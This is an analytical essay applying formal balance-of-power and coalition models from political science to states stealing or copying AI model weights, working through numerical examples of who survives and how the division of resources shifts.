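# Stolen AI model weights as a transfer of power in balance-of-power models

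## How balance-of-power models work and what is taken when an AI model is stolen

In a balance of power, several rival states all survive because none can overpower the rest. Political scientists have built mathematical models of this in which each state has a quantity of power, a rule determines who defeats whom, and the theorist works out when every state can expect to survive. One state takes power from another by conquering it, or by threatening to and extracting a concession, and the loser no longer has what the winner gains.

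An AI model consists of data, so a thief can copy it and leave the owner's version in place. If AI becomes a large part of what makes a state strong, theft will move power between states in a way that standard balance-of-power models leave out. The effect on everyone else, including states that had no part in the theft, is not obvious.

Suppose that five states, A to E, compete with one another and that A has trained the most capable AI model in the world. One night, intruders working for B get into A's network and copy the files that hold the model. If the model consists of a trillion numbers stored at two bytes each, the files total two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. By morning both A and B have the model, and A's engineers may notice nothing. C, D and E have lost nothing they owned, but they now have two rivals with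 such a model instead of one. They have to decide whether to side with A, side with B or stay neutral. Their choice depends on what B can do with its copy and on how alliances work when nobody can enforce a promise.

### What a thief can take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They start out random, and the developer runs a training program that adjusts them, often over months and across trillions of words of text, until the model writes, reasons and uses tools well. A thief who copies the final weights gets the product of the developer's money and effort, and needs only adequate machines to run the model. The thief can also train the model further, for instance to remove its safeguards, without understanding why the weights work.

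Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models more efficiently, including how to clean and mix the data, which designs fail at large scale, and how to serve more users with the same chips. A rival can get them by hacking into code and internal documents or by hiring staff who know them. They help the thief build new models of its own, whereas stolen weights provide one finished model that becomes outdated as the owner trains a successor.

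Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copier can do this with the kind of access a paying customer has, without breaking in. The new model gains part of the original's ability, mostly in the areas the questions covered. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but distillation is a kind of taking when a competitor does it without permission.

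Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. Nobody can copy it over a network, so a state that wants its rival's chips has to physically take them, which leaves the rival without them. B can't use stolen weights until it has machines to run them on, and every machine it assigns to them is unavailable for other work. Unlike weights and algorithmic secrets, compute therefore resembles the land, factories and armies that balance-of-power theorists had in mind.

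### Actors, resources and the rule of combat

The model in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) gives the clearest account of who survives and why. Earlier theorists had tried to apply cooperative game theory, the study of which coalitions form and how their members share the gains, to international politics. Niou and Ordeshook judged that this had done little to make the idea of a balance of power precise, and they made two changes. In their model, national leaders want more resources but temper that desire with the goal of keeping their countries in existence. Leaders also consider, before fighting or joining an alliance, how they would fare in the situations their actions would create.

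The two political scientists restated the theory in a 1987 paper on preventive war. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) expanded it into a book that adds economic growth, the costs of war and geography. The static version, which includes none of these, is the place to begin.

The model has a fixed number of actors, n. Each holds resources, a single quantity that measures its power. The resource vector r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) lists every actor's holdings, which add up to a total, R. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990), which presents a later version of the theory, describes resources as infinitely divisible and as something every state has, wants more of, and can use to overcome an adversary. This description is deliberately abstract. Soldiers, steel and money all count toward the single number, as would an AI model to the extent that it helps its owner prevail.

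In the static version R never changes. Nobody's economy grows, and fighting destroys nothing.

When two sides fight, the side with more resources wins and absorbs the loser's resources. Sides with equal resources cannot defeat each other. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (2010) write in *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, a chapter in the electronic edition of the same book, that the game's only explicit rule is that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. The players have no ideology or old friendships, and the static version of the model has no geography, so any player can ally with or attack any other.

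The actors in these models also have complete information. Each knows what the others hold, what they want and how any fight would end, and knows that the others know it too. Bluffing is therefore useless and nobody is taken by surprise. This makes the results clear-cut, but also somewhat unrealistic for a world in which actors spy on each other.

Aggression is limited in this model because every aggressor needs partners, and actors rank survival above gain. An actor would rather survive with one unit of resources than join a venture that gains it fifty now but ends in its elimination. Suppose that total resources, R, are 300 and that A, with 120, asks B to help it absorb a neighbour that holds 40. If A kept all 40, it would hold 160, more than everyone else combined. An actor with more than half of all resources, called a predominant actor, can and will defeat all the others together. B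 can foresee this, so it refuses or insists on a division that leaves A with no more than 150.

### Threats and counterthreats

A winning coalition is a group of actors that together hold more than half of R. It is a minimal winning coalition if it stops winning when any one member leaves. An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, because that coalition would stop winning without it.

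Suppose five actors, again called A to E, have resources of (120, 50, 50, 40, 40). The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. A can win with any single partner, since even with D or E it holds 160. B, C, D and E can win without A because they hold 180 together, but they need all four members, since losing even D or E would leave them with 140. There are thus five minimal winning coalitions, and every actor belongs to at least one.

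A threat is a winning coalition's proposal to redivide resources so that each of its members gains at the expense of someone outside it. For example, B, C, D and E might threaten to split A's 120 equally among themselves, which would make the division (0, 80, 80, 70, 70).

A counterthreat is a rival proposal in which the target of a threat names a different winning coalition. This coalition includes the target and at least one of the actors threatening it, and the target promises those actors at least as much as the original plan would have given them. For example, A can propose to B that the two of them, who together hold 170 units, take 35 units from E, give all 35 to B, and leave everyone else alone. The result would be (120, 85, 50, 40, 5). B prefers 85 to the 80 it would get under the original plan, so it deserts, and the coalition against A falls to 130.

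Some counterthreats aren't worth making because others can answer them in turn. A counterthreat is viable if it keeps the target alive and no further proposal can lead to the target's elimination. A's offer to B is viable because A is still essential in the new division (for instance, it wins with C, and neither wins alone). A could therefore break up the next conspiracy as it broke up this one. E has reason to protest and can make A a better offer, described below.

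### When every actor survives

Niou and Ordeshook distinguish two forms of stability and give a separate theorem for each. System stability means that no coalition can eliminate any actor. Resource stability, which is more demanding, means that no actor or coalition can change the present division of resources.

The theorem on system stability is that every actor survives if and only if every actor is essential.

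To see why being essential is enough, suppose a threatened actor i belongs to a minimal winning coalition M. The other members of M together hold at most half of R, but with i they hold more than half. So i can transfer enough to bring their combined resources to exactly R/2 and still have something left. It transfers R/2 minus the resources of M without i, and keeps the resources of M minus R/2, which is more than zero because M wins. If M has only two members, the transfer brings a single partner to exactly half, and an actor at exactly half has nothing further to gain from threats. In a larger coalition, the partners can go on quarrelling over shares and the bargaining takes more rounds, but i still has leverage because its partners need it to win and it always has enough to bring them to R/2.

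An actor that is not essential has no partners that need it. Suppose four actors W, X, Y and Z hold (80, 80, 80, 60). Any two of the larger three have 160 and can win without Z. If W and X threaten Z, it can propose that W, Y and Z absorb X instead, with W and Y taking 40 each. W and Y would then have 120 each, but because they hold 160 without Z, they can absorb Z as well and end with 150 each. Bribery fails too, since Z could raise one of the others only to 140 even by giving away everything it had. The larger three also have no reason to spare Z for the sake of their own future safety. If they shared Z's resources equally, they would have 100 each, and each would be essential in the remaining system.

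Z is doomed with 60 units out of 300, while E in the five-actor example is safe with 40. Unless an actor holds at least half the total, its safety depends on how its holdings combine with those of the others, not on size alone. A change in one actor's strength can therefore make another actor inessential, even if the second actor has lost nothing. The extreme case is a predominant actor. In the division (160, 50, 40, 30, 20), the largest actor wins alone and forms the only minimal winning coalition, so the other four are inessential.

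Later work has questioned the "only if" half of the theorem. *The Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2001) compares two assumptions about how deterrence works. On the strong assumption, a threatened country must itself be able to serve as a crucial partner in the coalition that deters the threat, and every member of a minimal winning coalition keeps all its resources. On the weaker assumption, which Horowitz regards as the traditional one, it is enough that some coalition is available to deter the threat, and even countries that belong to no minimal winning coalition keep all their resources. Z would then survive if Y could be counted on to lure W away from the attack for Y's own reasons.

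The disagreement is about what a weak state may rely on. For Niou and Ordeshook, it can rely only on protection it can buy. Under Horowitz's weaker assumption, it can rely on protection that others provide while pursuing their own ends. Such rescues have happened, but the stricter test is the better guide to which states are exposed, because a rescuer can change its mind and the weak state cannot make it stay.

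### The price of survival

In the division (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), all five actors are essential, so all five survive, but they do not all keep what they have. If A and B threaten to take 20 units each from E, which would leave (140, 70, 50, 40, 0), E can reply by ceding 30 units to A.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening division | 120 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 300 |
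| Threat by A and B against E | 140 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 300 |
| After E cedes 30 units to A | 150 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 300 |

A takes the offer because it gets 150 instead of 140 and does not have to fight. E survives with 10 units. B gets nothing, although it helped make the threat.

The figure of 30 comes from the theorem's arithmetic, because A needs 30 more units to reach half and A and E together hold 10 more than half. E has to cede that much because B is competing with it for A's cooperation. If E offered 21 units, A would have 141, slightly more than it gets from the attack, but B could then make a better offer by leaving A a bigger share of the spoils. B can keep improving its offer until A's total reaches 150. It won't go further, because A would then be predominant and would absorb B next. E can match B's final offer by ceding 30. The two offers are then worth the same to A,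 so E survives only if A prefers a gift to a war, which is a modest assumption.

A cannot demand more than 30 units, either. If A took all 40 of E's units, it would be predominant, so the other four, including E, would have to fight at once and would win with their combined 180 units.

The conspiracy against A from the start of the discussion of threats can end the same way. A had responded by offering B 35 of E's units. That would leave E with only 5, so E can instead cede 30 to A and keep 10. A then has 150, rather than the 120 it would have had from its bargain with B. A threat against the strongest actor can thus leave that actor with more resources, at the expense of one of the weakest.

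### When the division of resources holds

The bargaining stops after the transfer of resources. Under Niou and Ordeshook's theorem on resource stability, the division of resources is fixed only if one actor holds exactly half of the total.

In the distribution (150, 50, 50, 40, 10), B, C, D and E together have 150 units, the same as A, so they cannot defeat it. Every winning coalition must therefore include A. But A joins a coalition only if it gains by doing so, and any gain would give it more than half the total and make it predominant. Potential partners would refuse, because a predominant A could absorb them. A cannot act alone either, because the other four together can stop it. So no coalition forms and the distribution does not change. The four smaller actors, even E with its 10 units, are also essential and therefore safe, because A and any one of them form a minimal winning coalition.

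When every actor holds less than half of the resources, any actor's rivals together hold more than half and can threaten it. They can divide its resources among themselves without any of them becoming predominant, which makes the proposal attractive to all of them. The target may find a way to survive, as E did, but either it gives up resources or its counterthreat makes another actor lose some. For example, three actors with 100 units each are all secure in their existence, but they can still lose resources. If two of them threaten the third, it can save itself by ceding 50 units to one of the two, and the division becomes (150, 100, 50).

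If one actor holds more than half, of course, the division does not last, because that actor absorbs the others.

Resource stability thus depends on A holding exactly half of the total, 150 units, which guarantees the existing division. With 149 units A would still be open to bargains and threats, and with 151 it would destroy everyone else. No other actor will give A that extra unit in bargaining, but nothing in the model prevents A from getting it elsewhere.

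Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (2010) argue in *Resource stability and the balance of power*, another chapter of the book, that instability in how resources are divided, and not only threats to survival, can upset systems and lead to conflict. The five-actor example shows part of the reason, since E survived one threat by giving up three quarters of what it owned.

### Wagner's game among allies who cannot trust each other

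Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, built a similar model in the same year using a different method. Niou and Ordeshook ask which proposals a coalition could make and how a target could answer, while Wagner modelled the international system as a non-cooperative game in extensive form, a tree of moves in which each actor chooses for itself and no outside authority enforces agreements. Two states may attack a third together, but each has to watch how much the other is taking. If one ally absorbs the victim's resources faster and approaches half of the total, the other has good reason to switch sides and support the victim. Wagner concluded that victims stay independent partly because states cannot stop their allies from profiting unduly when they divide a victim, and suggested the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany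 as a possible example. Conflict of interest therefore promotes stability in this model, and a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce it. The most stable peaceful distributions of power are unequal, which fits with the role of the state that holds half of all resources in Niou and Ordeshook's theory.

Wagner's game does not allow voluntary transfers, so no actor can do what E did. In a note, however, Wagner reports that Robert Powell and Niou had each pointed out that, if transfers were allowed, the victim would hand one attacker just enough to bring it to R/2, provided that the other attacker had no time to respond before the transfer was complete. The victim would lose less this way than in a war.

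In these models, self-interested actors can protect one another without meaning to even if they cannot sign contracts, so the difference in method matters less than it may appear. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998), which tested predictions of this kind on a seven-player simulation, treats both lines of work as using the same idea of system stability, the continued survival of all participants. In 1990, Niou and Ordeshook moved to a non-cooperative game, with no outside mechanism for enforcing agreements, and again found that anarchy can yield stability in at least one world, "albeit an abstract one".

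### A constant total

In the static model, power moves through negotiated concessions as well as war. If A and B carry out their attack, they take E's 40 units and E is eliminated. If E instead gives A 30 units to prevent the attack, it survives. The total stays at 300 in both cases. Both are seizures, meaning transfers in which the taker gains what the loser gives up.

Wagner examined both constant-sum and nonconstant-sum systems. Ordeshook and colleagues define resource stability to allow one source of change, differences in the vitality of economies, and they include growth in their later chapters. A state that grows adds to the total by its own effort, without taking anything from other states.

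B's night raid on A's network is copying, a transfer in which B gains and A keeps what it had, so it is neither a seizure nor growth of this kind. B becomes stronger through work that A paid for, and R goes up, which the static model rules out by assumption.

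## Copying compared with seizing

Copying contradicts some assumptions of the static model and leaves others intact.

| Assumption of the static model | Does it hold when B copies from A? |
|---|---|
| Total resources never change | No. The total rises by the amount that B copies. |
| The loser gives up whatever the taker gains | No. A keeps everything it had. |
| Taking requires superior force or the threat of it | No. B can copy from a stronger actor without any partners. |
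| Every actor knows what the others hold | Only once the others discover the theft. |
| The side with more resources wins a fight and absorbs the loser's | Yes |
| No outside authority enforces promises | Yes |
| Actors rank survival above gain | Yes |
| A single quantity measures power | Yes, as a simplification |

If B copies k units, the total rises from R to R + k, so the level an actor must exceed to be predominant rises from R/2 to (R + k)/2. The arithmetic would be the same if B's own economy had grown by k. Unlike economic growth, which has no fixed ceiling, copying is limited to what other actors already have.

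Copying also removes the main restraint on taking from others. In the static model, an actor can take from a stronger one only as part of a coalition that outweighs it. *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) begins with a definition by Quincy Wright, a scholar of war, in which a balance of power keeps every state convinced that an aggressor would face an unbeatable combination of the others. A thief does not have to beat anyone, so in the five-actor example B, with 50 units, could copy from A, with 120, by itself. The other actors could punish B afterwards, but they could not stop the theft merely by being stronger.

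### Applying the theorems after a theft

No published balance-of-power model of three or more actors appears to include theft. Niou and Ordeshook's theorems are still useful, because they apply to any division of resources, however it came about. One can take the division after a theft, replace R with the new total, and work out which actors are essential and whether any actor holds exactly half. This extends the theorems to a case they were not designed for, and it leaves several things out.

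The shortcut treats the theft as a single event, after which nobody copies anything else and the total stays constant during bargaining. Real actors would expect more thefts. A counterthreat that is viable today may not be viable after the next theft, and an actor that expects to copy a rival's model next month may refuse a bargain it would otherwise accept.

It also leaves out the fact that stolen weights, unlike conquered land, become outdated. The k units that B gains may therefore shrink relative to what A holds unless B steals again or learns to make comparable models itself.

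Another difficulty is that the values of two copies of the same model cannot always be added together. If B conquers A after copying its weights, B gains A's data centres and factories but already has the model. The theorems count A's resources in full when B absorbs them or the two form an alliance. That is reasonable if the figure for each actor's resources represents what it can do with the model on its own machines, but less so if the figure represents the model itself.

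Finally, the shortcut assumes that everyone learns of the theft at once and can recalculate.

### How much a thief would have to copy

Suppose that an actor starts with r units out of a total of R. If it seizes k units, it has r + k and the total is still R, so it becomes predominant when

r + k > R/2, which means k > R/2 − r.

If it copies k units, it again has r + k, but the total is now R + k. It becomes predominant when

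r + k > (R + k)/2.

Doubling both sides gives 2r + 2k > R + k, and subtracting 2r + k from both sides leaves

k > R − 2r.

Since R − 2r equals 2(R/2 − r), the actor has to copy exactly twice as much as it would have to seize.

The factor of two arises because seizure weakens the actor's rivals and copying does not. At the start, the rivals together hold R − r, so they lead the actor by R − 2r. Seizing a unit reduces this lead by two, because the actor gains one and the rivals lose one, while copying a unit reduces it by only one.

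For example, suppose that A, B and C hold (40, 30, 30), so R is 100 and B's r is 30. If B seized 20 units from A, the division would be (20, 50, 30). B would hold exactly half, and seizing any more would make it predominant. If B copied 20 units instead, it would also have 50, but the total would be 120 and A and C would still have 70 between them. B would have to copy 40 units to hold exactly half, with 70 out of 140, and more than 40 to become predominant.

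### Why a copy cannot make the thief predominant

B could not copy 40 units from A, because A is only 10 units ahead. A copied model is only as good as the original, so if power is a single quantity, copying can raise a thief to its victim's level but not above it.

The thief can therefore never become predominant by copying, meaning that it can never hold more than all its rivals combined. If the victim holds v units of resources, then after the theft the thief holds at most v and the victim still holds v. The victim is one of the thief's rivals, so the rivals together hold at least v. At best the thief holds exactly half of all resources, and only if it has fully caught up with the victim and no third actor has any.

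The thief needs to copy more than the threshold of R − 2r units but can copy at most v − r. The difference is R − r − v, the total held by the actors other than the thief and the victim. In the division (40, 30, 30), B needs to copy more than 40 units but can copy at most 10, and the difference of 30 is C's holding.

The theft also cannot make anyone else predominant, because the others' holdings stay the same while the total rises. The same is true of each later theft, so if no actor is predominant at the start, no series of thefts can make one predominant, whoever the thieves are, as long as each thief stops at its victim's level. Seizure has no such limit. An actor that seizes enough from a stronger rival overtakes it, because the rival's holdings fall as the actor's grow.

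This proof assumes that power is a single quantity. A thief with more compute than its victim may get more out of the same weights. A thief that steals algorithmic secrets from several developers may also combine them into something better than any victim has.

The same limit affects what actors can offer one another for protection. In the five-actor example, E could not have offered A copies instead of ceding 30 units, because an actor with 120 units gains nothing by copying one with 40. Even if A could gain from copying E, it would have needed 60 copied units to reach half of the enlarged total. A strong actor, however, can compensate a weaker one with a copy and keep the original. The static model has no such transfers, which would let strong actors gain partners while giving up much less.

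### How copying can end predominance

In the static model, copying can end an actor's predominance, but force cannot. Suppose A, B and C hold (60, 25, 15). A can absorb both rivals, and neither is essential. If B copies from A before A attacks, the outcome depends on how much B copies.

| Units B copies | A | B | C | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 60% |
| 10 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 110 | 54.5% |
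| 20 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 120 | 50% |
| 35 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 135 | 44.4% |

Copying 10 units does not save B. A still has 60 against a combined 50, so it can defeat both rivals.

If B copies 20, A has exactly half of the total resources, so the division is resource stable by Niou and Ordeshook's theorem. All three actors are essential, because A can win with either B or C but cannot win alone.

In general, to end the predominance of an actor that holds r of the R units in the system, rivals have to copy at least 2r − R units between them. Here that is 120 − 100 = 20. If B copied 12 units and C copied 8, for example, A would again hold exactly half. If rivals could seize units from A instead, 10 would be enough, so ending predominance takes twice as many units by copying as by seizing, just as achieving it does.

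If B copies all 35 units of A's lead, the division becomes (60, 60, 15), and half of the total is 67.5. Any two actors can now defeat the third, since even C and one larger rival together have 75. All three are essential and will survive, but no actor holds exactly half, so the division is open to bargaining again.

Either C or A may lose units after B's theft from A. If A and B threaten to split C's 15 units, C can cede 7.5 of them to A, which brings A to exactly half the total and produces (67.5, 60, 7.5). The theft then ends with A having more units and C having fewer. If B and C threaten A instead, A can settle by ceding 7.5 units to B, which produces (52.5, 67.5, 15). A would then lose units that the theft itself had not taken. The theorem on survival does not determine which settlement the actors will reach.

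B has little reason to stop at 20 units for the sake of stability. If it copies 20, it has 45 and nobody can take any of them by threat. If it copies 35 and then has to appease A by ceding 7.5, it still has 52.5. If B copies k units, where k is between 20 and 35, and then cedes enough to bring A to exactly half the total, it keeps 35 + k/2, which rises with k. A thief that can copy the whole model will therefore do so, even though copying only part of it would have led to a resource-stable division.

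### Why the exactly-half division is fragile

When actors can only seize power from one another, a distribution in which one actor holds exactly half will persist. Van Belle describes a resource-stable system as frozen and points out that it must also be system stable, because no actor can fall to zero if the distribution of power never changes.

Copying unfreezes a division in which A holds exactly half of the total, because B or C can copy without A's consent or the other's help. Suppose the division is (60, 45, 15) and B copies one unit from A. The total rises from 120 to 121, so A's 60 units are now less than half. B and C together have 61 and can threaten A, which they could not do before. C would have had the same effect by copying one unit from B.

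State A cannot restore its position by copying, because no other state has more power than it does. It would have to grow through its own efforts, by exactly one unit for each unit its rivals copy. If it grew more slowly, it would remain below half of the total power, and if it grew faster, it would become predominant. Real states cannot measure power precisely enough to keep up this match, or even to know they have reached it.

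After B gains its extra unit, threats can lead to a transfer that again leaves one of the three with exactly half of the total. C could cede half a unit to A, giving (60.5, 46, 14.5), or A could cede 14.5 units to B, giving (45.5, 60.5, 15). The smaller transfer seems more likely. If B and C threaten A, A can offer B 14.5 of C's units, and C can then save itself by ceding half a unit to A. Still, the theft of one unit has made it possible for A to lose nearly a quarter of its units.

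If each theft ends in a settlement that restores A to half of the total, A recovers half of everything its rivals copy. A theft of k units adds k to the total, so A needs concessions worth k/2 to get back to half. The thief keeps half of its gain if it makes the concessions itself, and all of it if a third actor makes them. Either way, every theft sets off another round of threats. Niou and colleagues introduce their analysis of resource stability with the political scientist Robert Keohane's remark that bargains between actors never hold permanently, and copying gives actors one more reason to reopen them.

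### What the victim loses

A has 60 units in every row of the table above, so its absolute position is unchanged and it can still do all the research, manufacturing and administration it could before. Its share falls from 60 per cent to 44.4 per cent when B copies everything. A real developer might later lose customers to a thief that sells a cheaper service. That would reduce its absolute position too, but the loss would come from competition after the theft.

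The outcome of a conflict depends on how A's 60 units compare with everyone else's. Before the theft, A could absorb B and C and end up with all 100 units. Afterwards, it cannot absorb either of them without a partner, and they can make demands of it. A has lost no resources, but it has lost that opportunity and some of its security.

The victim's survival is not in danger, however, if it was the strongest actor before the theft and the thief does not overtake it. The strongest actor, A, is always essential. If A replaces one member of a minimal winning coalition that excludes it, the new coalition has at least as many resources as the old one, so it wins. Without A, it would lose, because it would be the old coalition with a member missing. Dropping any members that the new coalition does not need leaves a minimal winning coalition that includes A. A therefore always has partners that need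 it, and it can escape a threat by giving up some of its resources.

If B seized 35 units from A instead of copying them, the division would be (25, 60, 15). B would be predominant, and both A and C would face elimination. B has 60 units in either case, but copying leaves A able to defend itself with C's help.

### Wagner's results for totals that vary

Wagner examined the stability of both constant-sum and nonconstant-sum systems. Constant-sum systems with two to five actors can all be stable, and the most stable, in a well-defined sense, has three actors, contrary to much of the earlier literature. For each type of system, Wagner found at least one distribution of power that leads to both peace and the survival of every state. This is some evidence that a balance of power does not require a fixed total.

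A footnote in the same article supports this. William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) treated politics as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gains equal the other side's losses, and found it inherently unstable. Wagner argued that Riker's mistake was to assume that coalition members can enforce their agreements, not to assume that the game is zero-sum. States that copy from one another are no better able to enforce agreements than states that conquer one another, so if Wagner is right, the more important assumption, that agreements are unenforceable, still holds under copying.

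Wagner's results do not automatically carry over to theft. A game is nonconstant-sum if the players' total payoff can vary. It can vary because resources grow, or because the players have a common interest, such as avoiding the costs of war. Copying is a more specific case, in which one actor's possible gain depends on how far ahead another actor is. A theorem about growing economies or shared interests would need a new proof to cover copying.

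Wagner's finding that conflict of interest protects a victim may work differently when weights are copied. In Wagner's model, attackers compete for the spoils, and how much the victim keeps depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb resources compared with the time that states need to redirect their forces. Thieves do not compete in this way, because B and C can both copy A's AI model in full, which would turn (60, 25, 15) into (60, 60, 60), and neither copy leaves less for the other thief. C might still object to B's theft because a stronger B is more dangerous, but the theft would not take away anything that C wanted for itself.

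The victim of a theft also needs such rivalry less than the victim of a conquest does, because it keeps its resources. If A, B and C later fight over territory or data centres, which only one of them can have, the rivalry between allies that Wagner described would again protect the victim, starting from whatever division the thefts had produced.

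## Which coalitions can still block after a theft

In the three-actor examples, C sometimes faced demands for concessions after B copied from A, but the theft never put C's survival at risk. With four actors, a theft between two of them can leave a third with nobody who needs it as an ally.

A coalition can block every other coalition if it holds at least half of all resources, because nobody else can put together a majority. An actor is safe while others need it to block. Suppose A holds 40 units out of 100, B and C hold 49 between them, and D holds the remaining 11. A and D together have 51 units and can block B and C, while B, C and D together have 60 and A cannot stop them. Both sides need D, so each has a reason to preserve it. An actor that others need in order to block is also one that they need in order to win, so the test is still whether D is essential, meaning that it belongs to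 at least one minimal winning coalition.

### A theft that endangers a bystander

Suppose the four actors, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 29, 20 and 11 units, and C takes 20 units from A by copying or seizing them. Niou and Ordeshook did not consider such a case, but their survival theorem applies to both resulting divisions.

| | Before the theft | C copies 20 from A | C seizes 20 from A |
|---|---|---|---|
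| Division (A, B, C, D) | (40, 29, 20, 11) | (40, 29, 40, 11) | (20, 29, 40, 11) |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| A coalition wins with more than | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Minimal winning coalitions | AB (69), AC (60), AD (51), BCD (60) | AB (69), AC (80), BC (69) | AC (60), BC (69), CD (51), ABD (60) |
| Essential actors | All four | A, B and C | All four |

After C copies the weights, any two of the three larger actors can win together, and no coalition needs D. A and C could take D's 11 units and split them equally, which would produce (45.5, 29, 45.5, 0). A, B and C would all still be essential, so none of them has to protect D to keep itself safe. The theft therefore exposes D to elimination, even though D took no part in it and no actor lost any units.

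This follows from comparing D's 11 units with the gap between two opposing camps formed by the other three actors. If the gap is smaller than 11, the weaker camp wins with D and loses without it. If the gap is exactly 11, the stronger camp holds half of the total and needs D to exceed half. If the gap is larger than 11 however the three split, the stronger camp always wins by itself and D is inessential.

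| Opposing camps | Before the theft | C copies 20 from A | C seizes 20 from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B and C | 40 to 49, gap 9 | 40 to 69, gap 29 | 20 to 69, gap 49 |
| B against A and C | 29 to 60, gap 31 | 29 to 80, gap 51 | 29 to 60, gap 31 |
| C against A and B | 20 to 69, gap 49 | 40 to 69, gap 29 | 40 to 49, gap 9 |

C ends up with 40 units whether it copies or seizes A's 20 units, but A keeps those 20 if C only copies them. The total then rises to 120, so C and D's combined 51 units are not the majority they would be after a seizure. A and B can also hold C back without D. If C seizes the units, A and B have only 49 together and need D's help.

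However, this comparison makes seizure look safer for D than it is at most smaller amounts. Seizing exactly 20 units makes A and C trade places, which leaves the same four numbers in a different order, so D is still safe. If C seized only 10, the division would be (30, 29, 30, 11) and D would be as exposed as it is after copying. D is inessential whenever C seizes more than 1 unit but fewer than 19, or copies more than 2 units, up to the full 20.

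D is therefore in danger when the three larger actors are close to each other in strength, which both seizure and copying can bring about. A seizure that continues past that point weakens the victim until it needs small allies. Copying stops when the thief is as strong as its victim, which in this example is the point where D has least to offer.

A bystander is exposed in this way only if there are at least four actors. With three, a bystander can tip the balance only between the thief and the victim, and copying narrows the gap between them. A bystander that was essential before the theft therefore remains essential, and an inessential one may become essential, as C did when B copied 20 units from a predominant A.

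### If defenders have an advantage

All of this assumes that a bare majority wins. In practice, attackers often need a larger margin, because defenders fight from prepared positions. Suppose a coalition needs more than 60 per cent of all resources to win, so it must outweigh its opponents by more than three to two.

After C copies 20 units, a coalition needs more than 72 of the 120. A and B together have only 69, as do B and C. The minimal winning coalitions are AC, ABD and BCD, so D is essential again. The same is true for any required share from 57.5 per cent (69 out of 120) to just under two thirds. A defenders' advantage of about 1.35 to one is therefore enough to restore D's value as a partner.

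The theorem covers only the bare-majority rule, so the test applies only by analogy when the requirement is higher. It still suggests that D's danger depends on a military fact as well as on the theft.

### Coalitions that expel their own members

In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a different theory of coalitions, meant for ruling groups, such as juntas, in which no institution protects members from one another. In their model an actor chosen at random proposes a coalition, and the members vote with weights equal to their power. If the votes in favour exceed a required share of all the power present, the coalition eliminates everyone outside it. The survivors then repeat the process. When a coalition forms that nobody overturns, its members divide a prize in proportion to their power.

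Before accepting a proposal, a far-sighted actor considers whether its new partners will later turn on it. A coalition is self-enforcing, meaning that it will last, if no smaller group inside it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the rest. A single actor always counts as self-enforcing, so one can start there and check pairs, then trios, then larger groups. If several winning coalitions would last, the one with the least total power forms, because each member gets a larger share of the prize.

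Suppose the required share is 60 per cent and A, B and C hold 9, 5 and 3. A winning coalition then needs more than 10.2 of the total 17. A and B have 14 and could expel C, but A would then hold 9 of the remaining 14, or 64 per cent, and could expel B. B foresees this and refuses. C refuses a pact with A for the same reason. B and C have only 8 together, so no winning coalition forms and all three actors survive.

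Now B copies 3.5 units from A, and the division becomes (9, 8.5, 3). A and B together have 17.5, well above the 12.3 they need. Neither has more than 60 per cent of their combined total, so neither can expel the other afterwards. They can safely eliminate C, and no other pair can win. Here too, the theft has doomed an actor that had no part in it, because it has made the thief and its victim safe partners.

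Niou and Ordeshook's theorem implies the opposite result for both divisions. In (9, 5, 3), A is predominant because it holds 9 of the 17 units, so B and C do not survive. In (9, 8.5, 3), any two actors have a majority, so all three survive.

The two theories disagree about these divisions only because they use different winning rules. If the economists' model uses a bare majority, A eliminates both rivals before the theft and all three survive after it, as in the older theory. If the test for essential actors uses 60 per cent, all three are essential before the theft, but afterwards the only minimal winning coalition is A and B, which leaves C vulnerable.

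The models also disagree about a smaller theft, in a way that does not depend on the winning rule. If B copies 2 units, the division is (9, 7, 3) and a 60 per cent rule requires more than 11.4. A can win with B or with C, so all three actors are essential. By the logic of Niou and Ordeshook's proof, C could save itself by ceding 2.4 units to A, leaving A with exactly 11.4 and C with 0.6. In the economists' model, A and B can trust each other because A holds only 56 per cent of their combined 16 units. Nobody can cede power in that model, so C has nothing to offer that would change their minds.

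### The four-actor example under the other theory

Under a bare-majority rule, D does much better in the economists' model than in Niou and Ordeshook's. A pair of unequal actors never lasts under that rule, because the larger one can expel the smaller. A trio lasts if no member has more than half of the trio's power, except when two members are exactly equal.

In the opening division of (40, 29, 20, 11), three winning trios would last: B, C and D with 60 units, A, B and D with 80, and A, B and C with 89. B, C and D form the smallest, so they eliminate A, the strongest actor, even without a theft. If C first copies 19 units from A, the trio of B, C and D has 79 units and is still the smallest, though only one unit below A, B and D. A, the victim of the theft, is still eliminated, and D survives. D's share of the prize falls from 18 to 14 per cent because C takes a larger share. If C copies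 the full 20, three coalitions tie at 80 units each, and the model sets ties aside, so it does not determine which one forms.

In this model, a weak actor is an attractive coalition partner because it claims little of the prize. In a later version, members of a junta may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling coalition. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, by contrast, actors want each other's resources, and a strong actor under threat can use its own to buy off an attacker.

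The older model fits states better, because states cede territory, money and rights to one another, and a conqueror acquires the loser's factories and data centres. The economists' assumptions suit factions within a government, where a purged member's influence may disappear. The danger D faces in the four-actor example is therefore a serious possibility for a small state, but not a general rule about coalitions.

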